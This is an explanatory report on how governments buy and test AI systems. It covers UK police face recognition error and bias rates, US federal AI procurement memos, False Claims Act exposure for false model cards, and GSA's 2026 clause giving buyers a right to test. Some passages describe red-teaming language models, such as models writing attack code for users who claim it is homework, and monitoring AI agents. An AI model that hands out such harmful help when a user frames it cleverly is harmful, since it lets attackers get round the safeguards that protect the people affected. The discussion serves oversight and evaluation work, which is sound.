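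NPL later tested a more widely used system, the face search in the Police National Database. The *Summary* (2025) of the test, published by the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, reports that every UK police force can search the database's roughly 19 million custody photos, and that together they run around 25,000 face searches a month. The Home Office had supplied the forces with an algorithm from Cognitec, a face recognition company.

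NPL used photos of 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras, and the rest teenage police cadets. It mixed these into a gallery of about 180,000 real custody photos, divided evenly among Asian, Black and White men and women. The gallery contained another photo of the volunteer in 3,513 searches but not in a further 3,914, where any match above the threshold was therefore false.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports that, without a threshold, the right person came first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. This figure doesn't help a buyer much, because a search without a threshold also returns candidates when the person isn't in the gallery. NPL therefore measured the rates of correct and false identifications at five thresholds.

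| Threshold | Right person returned | False alerts, everyone | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

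At a threshold of 0.80, Black women triggered false alerts in 9.9 percent of searches, compared with 0.4 percent for Black men and 0.1 percent for White women. The ratio of almost 100 to 1 between Black and White women is uncertain because it rests on about one false alert in roughly 800 searches of White women. One more would have halved the ratio. However, NPL found the gap between White people and the other two groups far too large to attribute to chance.

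Raising the threshold to 0.90 removed the false alerts, but the system then returned the right person in 97.9 percent of searches for Asian volunteers, 91.3 percent for White volunteers and 86.9 percent for Black volunteers. A buyer who asks only for equal false alert rates could end up with unequal rates of missed matches.

The false alerts mainly threaten people already in the gallery, who may become suspects because they resemble someone else. Who is affected depends partly on whom the police search for. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women made up 37 percent of the top false candidates when NPL gave every group equal weight among the probes. When NPL weighted the probes to match police arrest figures, Black women's share fell to 9 percent, and White men became the largest group at 29 percent.

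Real searches are harder than NPL's test. The national database holds about 100 times as many photos as NPL's gallery, so each search has far more chances to find a lookalike. NPL's probe photos were also mostly sharp and well posed, while police often start from security camera footage. The photos in a police gallery can be poor too. Scotland's biometrics commissioner and police inspectorate found a "sizeable portion" of custody images from 2019 to 2024 unusable for forensic face recognition, according to Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%*.

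### What the police and the Home Office did with the results

Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which significantly reduced the bias. But the share of searches that produced a potential match fell from 56 percent to 14 percent. Forces complained about losing leads, and the council reversed its decision a month later.

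The two percentages don't show how many of the lost leads were correct. In NPL's test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only about 7 percent of the true matches, while the police lost three-quarters of their potential matches. Either many of the matches the police lost were false, or true matches score much lower when the photos are bad, or both.

The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold the police were using. But the Home Office did disclose that the system finds the right person in over 99 percent of searches at the operational setting. In NPL's table, that rate suggests a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where the differences between groups are large.

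The police could adjust the threshold, as Young had wanted for US agencies, and they, not the supplier, chose to return to a setting they knew was biased. A clause in the purchase contract binds the supplier, so it offers little protection when the buyer prefers the riskier option. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, couldn't step in earlier because nobody had told it about the bias until late November 2025, according to its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). Essex Police, by contrast, paused its live facial recognition cameras after academics found that they were significantly more likely to identify Black people, Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*.

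The Home Office relied on officers to catch the errors. It requires a trained user and an investigator to check every potential match and look for other evidence. In November 2026, police inspectors found that some investigators didn't know the results were only intelligence, and that some made too few further inquiries (Bot Mutiny, *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests*, 2026). One man spent almost 10 hours in custody over a burglary in a city he had never visited, after the software confused him with someone else (Wilding and Booth, *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*).

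The Home Office used an open competition to buy an Idemia algorithm for its new national service. The selection criteria included how well the bidders' algorithms performed in the Home Office's own test environment, according to its *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia evaluation. A bidder could therefore lose the contract if its algorithm performed poorly in those tests.

The National Physical Laboratory tested the Idemia algorithm on the same volunteers' photos. According to its *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), the algorithm made no errors at any threshold between 3052 and 3981 on Idemia's own scale. Outside that range, differences between groups reappeared. At 7727, for example, the algorithm found 95.3 percent of Black men but 90.2 percent of Black women. The Home Office's good result therefore depends on keeping the threshold within the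 error-free range, and police can still change the national settings as a matter of policy.

A perfect score also has a margin of error. If a system makes no errors in 3,900 independent searches, its true false alert rate could still be almost 0.08 percent, at 95 percent confidence. At 25,000 searches a month, that rate would produce about 19 false alerts. The real uncertainty is larger, because the test searches involved only 401 people and a much smaller gallery than the police use.

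In November 2026 the UK government announced plans for a law on police use of face recognition. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) says a new independent body would have powers to monitor compliance and enforce standards. Depending on the law's final text, the body could act on a police force's choice of threshold, which a supplier's contract cannot do.

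### Why a low error rate can still produce mostly false alerts

Suppose cameras at a station scan 100,000 travelers, 20 of whom are on a police watchlist. The system performs as Cognitec's did at a threshold of 0.85 in NPL's test, with a true positive rate of 97.4 percent and a false alert rate of 0.2 percent. It finds about 19 of the 20 people on the watchlist. It also produces false alerts for about 200 of the other 99,980 travelers, so only about one alert in 11 is correct.

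Now suppose detectives use the same system at the same threshold to search for 1,000 suspects, 500 of whom are in the gallery. They get 487 correct matches and one false alert, so almost every match is right. The only thing that changed is the proportion of people who were there to be found. If that proportion is *q*, the share of alerts that are correct is

*q* × TPR / (*q* × TPR + (1 − *q*) × FAR),

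where TPR is the true positive rate and FAR the false alert rate. A supplier can promise the two rates, but only the buyer can estimate *q*, so a buyer should do this sum for its own use before it accepts a figure like "99.8 percent accurate".

A stricter threshold can make scanning crowds more practical. Bot Mutiny reported that police in Western Australia scanned 1,380,882 faces in a five-month trial, made 122 arrests and counted nine incorrect alerts. Those errors are 0.0007 percent of the faces scanned but about 7 percent of the alerts, assuming one correct alert for each arrest. The share of alerts is more relevant to someone the police have just stopped. Civil Liberties Australia disputes how the police calculated their error rate.

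### How much of this works for language models

Some of these methods apply directly to AI models. An agency buying a chat assistant can have an independent laboratory test the competing products on questions the vendors have never seen, then use the results to choose the winner, as the Home Office did with face recognition. The false alert calculation also applies to filters that look for misuse. If staff send a million requests a month, 50 of which are malicious, a filter that wrongly flags 0.2 percent of the harmless ones will produce about 2,000 false alarms.

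Language models are harder to test this way than face recognition. Two photos either show the same person or they don't, so NPL could mark every answer right or wrong. A language model may be used for tasks as different as drafting letters and writing software, and experts can disagree about whether an answer gives an attacker real help. The failure rate therefore depends heavily on which requests the testers choose and what they count as a failure.

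For the same reason, a language model has no single pair of error rates to put in a contract. It might refuse nearly every request about nerve agents and still write attack code for anyone who says it is for homework. The buyer also has no single setting, like the similarity threshold in face recognition, that trades all of these risks against usefulness. The buyer can make an individual filter stricter, but that filter covers only some of the harms.

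The developer of a hosted language model may also replace the tested version within months. The police, by contrast, were still using Cognitec's version 5.5, released in 2020, when NPL published its results in 2025, so the findings described the system in service. By then Cognitec had reached version 5.9, and NIST had recorded improvements along the way, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. NPL's error rates do not apply to that newer version.

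## The 2025 White House memos: less testing for danger, more disclosure about bias

Vought's April 2025 memo, which ended Young's face recognition terms, gave agencies more freedom to test AI products themselves but less information from suppliers about dangerous ones. It dropped Young's requirement for red-teaming results and her list of risks to test for. The next documents agencies had to request, starting in December 2025, were about political bias.

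### What Vought kept and dropped

Vought kept the main exclusions in Young's memo, including those for intelligence agencies and National Security Systems. The comparison below covers only what falls outside those exclusions.

| Contract term | Young, September 2024 | Vought, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Agency's right to test the system | Required for AI that affects rights or safety | Required, where applicable, for all covered AI |
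| Testing by outsiders for the agency | Included | Not mentioned |
| Test data | Agency's own, kept from the vendor where practicable | Agency's own; the vendor should not have access |
| Agency's freedom to disclose results | Contract must not restrict it | Contract must not restrict internal disclosure |
| Notice of new AI features | Agencies should require it | Agencies should consider requiring it |
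| Return to an earlier version | Agencies should consider it | Agencies are encouraged to require it |
| Reports of serious incidents within 72 hours | Required as far as practicable for AI that affects rights or safety | No equivalent |
| Red-teaming results | Required for general-purpose generative AI | No equivalent |
| List of risks to test for | Nine categories, starting with weapons information | No equivalent |

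The change in the first row is a gain for buyers. Under Young's memo, an agency buying a chat assistant to draft letters would have received a red-teaming report but no right to try any attacks. Under Vought's, it receives no report, but its contract must let it regularly evaluate the assistant's "performance, risks, and effectiveness", for example every quarter. An agency with its own red team could learn more this way than from a supplier's report. An agency without one will probably learn less, because the supplier doesn't have to hand over anything about attacks. The agency may let the supplier do the testing, as under Young's memo, but it must then monitor the work closely.

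Vought also told agencies to test proposed products before choosing a winner, "to the greatest extent practicable". But he didn't tell them to test for help with weapons, cyberattacks or deception. His memo mentions red-teaming once, in a footnote about general testing standards that the memo does not govern.

Vought replaced Young's detailed terms for biometrics and generative AI with a promise of "playbooks" on both subjects. He also told GSA to build an online collection of purchasing resources for executive branch agencies only. The collection could include standard contract clauses.

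The administration presented the changes as a way to speed up purchases. In the White House (2025) announcement, Greg Barbaccia of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer blamed agencies' slow adoption of AI largely on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes".

### "High-impact" uses

Contracts must also support the risk practices in a companion memo from the same day, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). It replaces Young's two categories, AI that affects rights and AI that affects safety, with one called "high-impact AI". A use is high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision or action that significantly affects, for example, critical infrastructure or someone's civil rights, safety or access to government services.

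OMB presumes that 15 kinds of use are high-impact. One is the design, development or use of hazardous chemicals or biological agents, and another covers several police uses, including hacking into computers. As in Young's memo, the categories depend on what the agency does with the AI. Relying on a model to design experiments with a dangerous virus is a high-impact use, but writing job advertisements with the same model is not.

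For high-impact uses, agencies must test the system before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it and provide human oversight. An agency that cannot see the model, its code or its data must still test the system. It can send the system questions and observe the answers, or give the vendor test data and get the results back. The second method is hard to reconcile with Vought's advice to keep test data from the vendor.

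Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to document these practices, and they must stop any high-impact use that doesn't comply. Small, time-limited pilots are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer approves them. That officer can also waive a requirement that would increase risk overall or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations, but must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days.

The companion memo's list of ways AI can cause harm includes outputs that "lower the barrier for people to take intentional and harmful actions", but OMB did not attach a specific test to this misuse risk.

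### The order against "woke AI"

In July 2025 Trump turned to the content of models' answers. Executive Order 14319, published as Federal Register's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), directs agency heads to buy only large language models developed in accordance with two "Unbiased AI Principles":

- **Truth-seeking.** The model answers factual questions truthfully, gives priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledges uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
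- **Ideological neutrality.** The model is a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate answers in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into its answers unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them.

Trump argued that ideological goals make models less accurate. He cited one model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the US Founding Fathers when generating images, and another that refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other groups. He wrote that the government should hesitate to regulate what private customers buy, but has an obligation not to buy models that sacrifice accuracy to ideology.

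The order contains a stronger remedy than anything in Young's red-teaming provision. Contracts must require the vendor to pay for removing the model if the agency terminates the contract because the model broke the principles and the vendor didn't fix it within a reasonable time. But the order also directed OMB to let vendors satisfy the transparency part of the neutrality principle with documents, which could include the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a user's question).

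### Four required documents and a longer optional list

OMB carried out the order on December 11, 2025, three weeks late, by issuing *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). The memo, M-26-04, applies to any language model an agency buys, regardless of its intended use. It exempts National Security Systems and models under free, open-source licenses, though OMB encourages agencies to apply the principles to those too.

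Agencies had to include bias terms in every solicitation or order for a language model issued after that date, and to update their purchasing policies by March 11, 2026. They should add the terms to existing contracts where practicable, at the latest before exercising an option to extend. The memo expires on December 11, 2027 unless OMB decides otherwise.

In every solicitation for a language model, agencies must request:

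- an acceptable use policy, which separates appropriate uses from inappropriate ones;
- a model, system or data card, a document that often summarizes the training process, known risks and mitigations, and test scores;
- resources for users, such as tutorials or developer guides;
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles, which can be as simple as an email inbox.

Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) pointed out that many developers already publish some of this information. The request is therefore easy to reconcile with the rule that agencies buying commercial products generally shouldn't demand technical information that isn't available to the public.

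An agency that wants more information can ask how training affected factual accuracy, what the system prompt contains, which outputs the filters block, and how bias tests were done and what they found. If the vendor didn't develop the model, the agency can ask what an intermediary changed. It can also ask about work done outside the United States and changes made to satisfy foreign regulators.

This optional list includes the "use of red teaming" to protect against "incidents of bias in generated output". Young's list began with weapons information, and she required the results. OMB's item covers only bias, and a vendor could answer it by describing its process without giving any failure rates. The answer about filters might show that a model blocks instructions for making explosives, but not how often the block fails. Any request for additional information should focus on actions "directly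 relevant" to the two principles.

A developer may also include results from weapons or cyberattack tests in a model card, but OMB set no minimum content, so a card without them can still satisfy the memo. An agency that wants those results can request them separately or use the right under Vought's April memo to evaluate risks.

OMB was more realistic than Young about resellers. It acknowledged that what they can supply depends on whether the developer cooperates, and told agencies to take this into account. This makes it easier for small resellers to bid but reduces the pressure on developers to share their test results.

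### Can an agency measure neutrality?

Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, supports the goal but doubts that agencies can enforce it. In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, Hickok (2026) argued that models' answers vary from one attempt to the next and that every AI system has bias in its data and design. Hickok also objected that the memo relies on vendors' own tests, which vendors can optimize their products to pass.

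Truthfulness is easier to test than neutrality, because many factual questions have agreed answers. An agency could write 1,000 of them and count the model's errors. To test neutrality, OMB suggests pairs of prompts on political topics. A tester might ask for one essay in favor of a tax cut and another against it, then compare how often the model refuses each request.

If the model refuses 3 percent of requests from one side and 5 percent from the other, the difference could well be due to chance in a test of 500 pairs. With 5,000 pairs, chance would be a very unlikely explanation, but the agency would still have to decide whether a two-point gap violates the contract, because OMB gave no threshold. The result also depends on who chooses the topics. Some pairs are not equivalent because one of the two essays would have to rely on false claims. A model that refused to write that essay might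 be following the truth-seeking principle while appearing to break the other one.

Enforcement also depends on whether officials want to act. Hickok and other campaigners told OMB that Grok, a model from Elon Musk's xAI, had repeated conspiracy theories and Holocaust denial talking points. As of March 2026 agencies were still using Grok, and its updated model card did not contain the word "bias". The government's 18-month contract with xAI dates from September 2025, before the memo, so agencies had to add the new terms only where practicable.

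Jose Arrieta, a former chief information officer at the Department of Health and Human Services, viewed the memo more favorably. Arrieta told Federal News Network that it was "not about banning models at all" and would support purchasing staff in asking vendors harder questions. But Arrieta wondered how agencies would audit a model without an explicit audit policy, and which failures would justify terminating a contract for cause.

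Some agencies have tried to make the principles more concrete. In January 2026 the Pentagon ordered its AI office to set benchmarks for "model objectivity" within 90 days and use them as a primary purchasing criterion, according to McCarter & English's *Flag On The Field*. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's contracting policy chief later sent acquisition leaders guidance on both principles. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that GSA rewrote the bias terms for its own binding clause, and that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to the clause.

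### When a false test result becomes fraud

A supplier that gives an agency a false document may be liable under the False Claims Act, which appears in the U.S. Code's *False claims* section. Anyone who knowingly makes a false statement material to a false claim for government money owes three times the government's damages, plus a civil penalty of $5,000 to $10,000 before adjustment for inflation. The court may reduce the multiple to two if the supplier reports the violation within 30 days of learning of it, cooperates fully and comes forward before any case or known investigation has begun.

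"Knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, and the government doesn't have to prove an intent to defraud. Private individuals can sue in the government's name, so an engineer who sees that a published score doesn't match the test records could start a case. The government recovered a record $6.8 billion under the Act in 2025, according to Steptoe's *False Claims Act Year in Review*.

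The Act can also apply to a developer that has no contract with the agency, because it covers anyone who knowingly "causes" a false claim or statement. If a developer knowingly gives a reseller a false model card to use in a federal bid, the developer may be liable even though only the reseller signed the contract. A reseller that didn't know the card was false would have a good defense, unless it ignored obvious signs.

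Under the False Claims Act, a false statement is material if it has a natural tendency to influence payment or is capable of influencing it. OMB's memo says that agencies "should" identify the relevant document requirements as material to eligibility and payment. Its stated purpose is to support termination for default when a vendor refuses to correct a violation, and it never mentions the Act. By contrast, a contract clause on contractors' diversity programs that Trump ordered in March 2026 cites the Act's definition directly, as Fox Rothschild's *FCA 101 Materiality* (2026) explains.

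In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court held that calling a requirement a condition of payment does not automatically make it material. Courts also look at what the government does when it learns of a violation. If agencies keep paying for a model after its bias becomes public, the supplier can argue that bias didn't affect their decision to pay. *Federal AI Contracts and the New Era of False Claims Act Enforcement* (Fina and Suzor, 2025) describes a similar difficulty with errors in general, since agencies knowingly accept some inaccuracy when they buy AI. *Escobar at Ten* (Benedetto, McHale and Schapiro, 2026) reports that courts still disagree about how to apply the 2016 decision.

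The label may still help to prove that the supplier knew the requirement was material. Bloomberg Law's *An Underused, Powerful Tool Can Fend Off False Claim Act Charges* (2026) recommends that defendants argue they did not know this, which is harder to do if the contract labels the requirement material.

Suppose a model card reports that an assistant refused 98 percent of requests for biological weapons instructions, but the developer's test log shows 80 percent. The card's figure is false, and the log is strong evidence that the developer knew or should have checked. It is less clear that the false figure is material, because OMB asks for the card to help agencies judge truthfulness and neutrality, and the developer could argue that a weapons score had no bearing on payment. An agency that cares about the score should write it into the contract and say that payment depends on its accuracy.

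If the 98 percent came from an honest mistake in the test software, the agency would have only its contract remedies. The same is probably true if the score was accurate when the developer published it and a later update weakened the filter. If the developer left all weapons tests off the card, the agency may have no false statement to sue over.

The damages also depend on what the agency lost. If it paid $2 million for an assistant that was worth only $1.5 million with the weaker safeguard, the loss is $500,000 and triple damages are $1.5 million. But xAI charges $0.42 per agency for Grok. If a court based the damages on that price alone, they could not exceed $1.26, so the civil penalties would matter far more.

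Proving the case may require a version of the model that no longer exists. Fina and Suzor warn that a model can change before litigation begins, so preserving the evidence is essential. The agency can require the developer to keep the tested version, the prompts and the test logs for several years after the contract ends.

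## The General Services Administration's 2026 clause: the buyer's right to test

Vought's April 2025 memo told agencies to secure a right to test the AI they bought, but left each agency to write its own contract term. In 2026 GSA wrote a term, clause 552.239-7001, for agencies that buy through its contracts. The clause lets the government run automated tests on the system its staff use and suspend that system at any time. The supplier must help with the tests and report changes that make the system worse.

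### Three versions in seven months

According to *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions*, GSA published the first draft of the clause on March 6, 2026, in the notice of an upcoming "refresh", its periodic update of the Multiple Award Schedules. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* describes Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over permitted uses of Anthropic's model as background to the draft. Suppliers asked for more time, so on March 19 GSA moved the comment deadline from March 20 to April 3 and left the clause out of that refresh, the 31st.

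In April the law firm Bradley (2026) expected GSA to include the clause in Refresh 32. GSA would send every Schedule holder the same contract amendment, called a mass modification, and holders would have 60 days to accept it or risk losing their contracts. Instead, GSA rewrote the clause and asked for comments again. It published the second draft in the Federal Register on June 17 as *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), with comments due by August 3. GSA had not yet decided whether to proceed by deviation, formal rulemaking or both.

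GSA first issued the clause as a class deviation, which departs from the codified regulations for a whole category of contracts and does not need the public notice and comment that a formal rule does. GSA's *RGO-2026-01* (2026), the memo that lists its deviations, lets contracting offices use the new wording immediately and requires them to use it from the effective date. GSA added the AI clause to that memo on September 28, and the clause became mandatory for new contracts on October 19. Contracting officers may also add it to existing contracts. Will reported that the wording remains agency policy until GSA rescinds it or turns it into a regulation, and that the rulemaking will include another comment period.

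That rulemaking was still to come on November 27, when *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, by the technology writer Zava (2026), recommended the clause as a model for private buyers. GSA planned to add the clause to the Schedules through Refresh 34 on November 6, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. If GSA kept to that date and gave contract holders the 60 days that Bradley described, they have until about January 5, 2027 to accept. An agency that orders from an existing Schedule contract before then should check whether the contract contains the clause.

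The table compares the terms that matter most for testing and safeguards. The June wording comes from the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), a trade association's response to the draft.

| Term | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases covered | All "Artificial Intelligence capabilities" | Contracts in which a language model will process government data, with exceptions | Products in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data |
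| Supplier's duty on truthfulness | "Commercial efforts" | Absolute | "Reasonable efforts" |
| Notice of a change that weakens guardrails or performance | Within 7 days of identifying it | Same | Same |
| Trial of a successor model | Reasonable efforts: 30 days for major versions, 15 for minor ones | Reasonable efforts | As in March, with a looser rule if a third party withdraws the old model |
| Notice of the supplier's own breaches | Security incidents only | Any known breach, within 72 hours | Material violations, within 72 hours |
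| Suspension | Until the supplier fixes performance problems | Same | At any time |
| Supplier's liability for the cost of removing the model | Reasonable costs, no cap | Cap left for the contracting officer to fill in | At most 25% of the affected order |
| Rank against the supplier's commercial terms | Above | Above | Above |

The final scope includes chatbots, agents and office software with AI features. It excludes AI that a contractor uses only inside its own business, such as a consultant's drafting tool, unless the contracting officer decides otherwise.

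### Testing the system that staff use

GSA's March draft let the government run automated tests at any time on the version of the system its staff use. The government could use its own benchmarks, which are sets of test questions with a rule for scoring the answers. The final clause keeps this right. The tests can cover bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor the government chooses, so an agency can test whether a system will help with weapons or cyberattacks without negotiating a separate term.

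The wording also means that the agency tests the model together with anything an integrator has added, such as a filter, standing instructions or a search tool for internal documents. This helps an agency learn what its employees could get the assistant to do. It is less useful for learning what the model could do if the filter failed, and an agency would have to negotiate separately to test the model alone.

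The word "automated" may limit the right. A program that sends 5,000 prompts and scores the answers clearly qualifies, and a program that rewrites each failed attack and tries again probably does too. The right may not cover a human expert who spends two days talking the assistant into writing an exploit. The FAR's general clause gives the agency a right to test what the contractor offers for acceptance, but an agency that wants human red-teaming throughout the contract should ask for it in the order.

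GSA also softened the contractor's duty to help with testing. The March version required the contractor to provide tools and interfaces for running the government's benchmarks on the production system. The final clause requires only best efforts to do so, according to Zava, who advises buyers to try out the testing process during the pilot. Otherwise, a contractor might offer a separate copy of the model for testing, and the results would not show how the live service behaves.

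The March draft protected the government's test questions by letting it keep its benchmarks secret and by classing them as Government Data, which suppliers could not use to train models. In principle, this deals with the problem of leaked questions that Young raised in 2024. But when an agency tests a hosted model, its prompts still pass through the supplier's or developer's servers, and the agency has to trust those companies not to learn from them. The final clause adds a category called "government usage context", for records that reveal how the government works or support a material inference about its nonpublic priorities or methods. A log of the attacks an agency had tried would probably qualify.

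A developer's standard terms may forbid customers from probing its safeguards. The GSA clause overrides conflicting commercial terms, including those a user accepts by clicking a button or visiting a website, so an integrator can't cite its own license to stop a test. But a developer outside the contract could still treat a burst of attack prompts as misuse and block the integrator's account. The agency's complaint would then be against the integrator.

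### The ban on refusals that GSA dropped

The March draft would have restricted safeguards by barring an AI system from refusing a request on the basis of the supplier's "discretionary policies" and by letting the government use the system for any lawful purpose. Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026) points out that this would have affected filters and other guardrails that go beyond what the law requires. GSA added that suppliers would not have to retrain a model or alter its weights, the numbers it learned in training. A supplier might therefore have had to remove a filter that blocked attack code, but could have left in place a refusal the model had learned in training.

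An agency can have good reasons to want fewer refusals. For example, its security staff may need working attack code to check whether a patch has fixed a flaw. But the draft applied the ban to every AI purchase, including an assistant for a mailroom. It would also have required suppliers to switch off some protections while reporting changes that weakened other guardrails. GSA dropped both the ban and the broad license in June, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*. The new license covers only the purposes in the contract and the commercially available features needed to fulfill it.

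Protecting government data can also conflict with monitoring for misuse. The June draft required controls that keep the supplier's staff from reading prompts and answers during normal operations. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement asked whether this prohibited human review for safety or to catch abuse. A developer that never looks at suspicious conversations may not notice an employee, or an intruder using the employee's account, extracting attack code a piece at a time. The final clause allows security, maintenance and similar providers to access government data, but only as far as needed to perform the contract. An agency that wants the developer to investigate suspected misuse would be wise to list that work in the contract.

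The agency can also do some monitoring itself of AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. The contractor must supply a summary of the intermediate actions, the sources the system retrieved and the model chosen for each step, as far as the system records them. After a failure, the summary can help the agency find where an attack got through. According to Zava, GSA cautions in the clause that the summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning".

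### Red-teaming is left to the buyer

GSA's March draft did not mention red-teaming. Its closest requirement was a duty to keep improving the detection of problems, including by regularly checking the system's outputs against verified facts. Such checks would catch factual errors, but not a willingness to write malware. The final clause permits the buyer to test and requires the supplier to cooperate, but none of the duties that Will, Zava or Wiley's alert describe requires the supplier to red-team.

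The documents an agency can request do not fill this gap. In both drafts, GSA asked for enough "existing commercial documentation" to show compliance, such as known limitations, performance metrics, and the methods used to test for bias. The June draft also asked for any other information the government needs to evaluate the model's performance, risks and effectiveness, which could include red-teaming results. But a supplier only has to hand over what already exists, so one that has never tested whether its product could help with biological weapons has nothing to provide. The June draft also exempted trade secrets, as Crowell & Moring noted, and a developer could argue that its collection of successful attacks is a trade secret. The final clause still lets the government request documents about bias testing.

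The March draft barred the government from disclosing a supplier's confidential documents unless the law required it. One agency might therefore not have been able to share its red-teaming results with the next agency to buy the same model, although GSA could have run its own tests once and shared those results.

GSA's buyers can therefore try attacks but may receive no test results to start from, much as under Vought's memo. A small agency with no testers may never use its right to test, and as Zava puts it, without a test suite "an evaluation window is just a countdown". GSA's arrangement with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's testing body, may help.

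An agency can add a deliverable to its order, such as a red-teaming report on attack code and biological weapons, due before acceptance. It could then use the supplier's report to decide where to look, and check a sample of the attacks on the live system.

### When a developer swaps the model

Suppose an integrator uses a developer's hosted model to run a chat assistant for an agency, under a $2 million order that includes the final clause. On Monday, March 1, 2027, the developer announces that it will retire the model on April 30 and recommends a successor. That much notice is realistic, since Zava reports that on September 30, 2026, Anthropic gave developers 61 days' warning that it would retire a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

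Because the developer controls the retirement, the clause's looser rule applies. The integrator has five business days after receiving the developer's notice to pass it on, so it must tell the agency by March 8. If the notice goes through a cloud host that forwards it a week late, the integrator's five days start a week late. The integrator must make best efforts to give the agency access to the successor as soon as it becomes available, but the agency has no guaranteed trial period. The June draft would have required 30 days' written notice before a planned replacement, regardless of who developed the model.

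A developer that sells directly to the agency has more to do, because it sets the retirement date itself. It must use reasonable efforts to give the agency access to both models side by side for at least 30 days, which here means making the successor available by March 31. For a minor version, 15 days is enough. GSA's March draft did not define "major" and "minor", and developers choose their own version numbers. An agency could avoid disputes by stating in its order that any change of the underlying model counts as major.

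Once it has access, the agency sends the same 1,000 attack requests to the old assistant and the new one. The old assistant gives harmful answers to 12 and the new one to 31. If the two were equally resistant, chance would produce a gap that large only about three times in 1,000, so the agency can be fairly confident that the new version is weaker against these attacks. With 100 requests and results of one and three, it could conclude almost nothing. The agency needs a benchmark large enough to detect such changes before the notice arrives, because starting to write one on March 8 could use up most of the trial.

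The agency can send its results to the integrator and ask for a stricter filter. It can also restrict the assistant to less sensitive work, or suspend it when the new model replaces the old one. It cannot make the developer keep the old model running, so suspension would leave the staff without an assistant. An agency that wants the right to reject a successor and end the order without a penalty should put a pass mark in the order and state what happens if the new model doesn't meet it.

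An unannounced change would be harder to deal with. Suppose the developer changes the model on June 7 without renaming it, and the new version writes attack code more readily. If the integrator discovers this on June 28, it has until July 5 to notify the agency, which by then will have used the new version for four weeks. The seven days start when the contractor identifies the change, so an integrator that never tests may never have to report anything. The notice must describe the change, its purpose, how the contractor evaluated it, and any negative effects the contractor found. An integrator that only rents the model may not know the purpose. The agency can protect itself by running its benchmark every week or month, without waiting for a notice.

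If the integrator knew about the change and didn't disclose it, it has breached the clause. It must report a material violation to the contracting officer within 72 hours, but a company that hid the change may well not report the violation either. The agency can suspend the assistant immediately. GSA's March and June drafts gave agencies the right to suspend use but had no provision on payment, so an agency paying a fixed monthly fee should specify in its order that the fee stops during a suspension.

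The agency may also terminate for cause, but the clause then limits what it can recover for removing the model to a quarter of the order's value. The limit is $500,000 on a $2 million order, but an agency that pays the heavily discounted price of $0.42 for Grok could recover less than 11 cents. In both drafts, the supplier owed removal costs only for breaching the bias principles. It would not have owed them for an assistant that wrote attack code on request, however much the agency spent replacing it.

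### Suppliers' objections to the burden

The June draft required contractors to pass its terms down the entire supply chain, including to developers and operators that might have no part in the main contract (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026). A contractor could instead have each company sign a statement that it had carried out the requirements.

The Coalition argued that neither route would work. Major developers sell on standard, non-negotiable terms and don't sign statements for individual customers' contracts. An integrator often learns about a model change only if the developer publishes release notes. Yet the draft made the integrator responsible for giving advance notice of changes, and for disclosing within 30 days of award whether the developer had configured the model to comply with foreign rules. The Coalition wanted contractors to owe only "commercially reasonable efforts", with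 protection from liability when a developer refused to cooperate.

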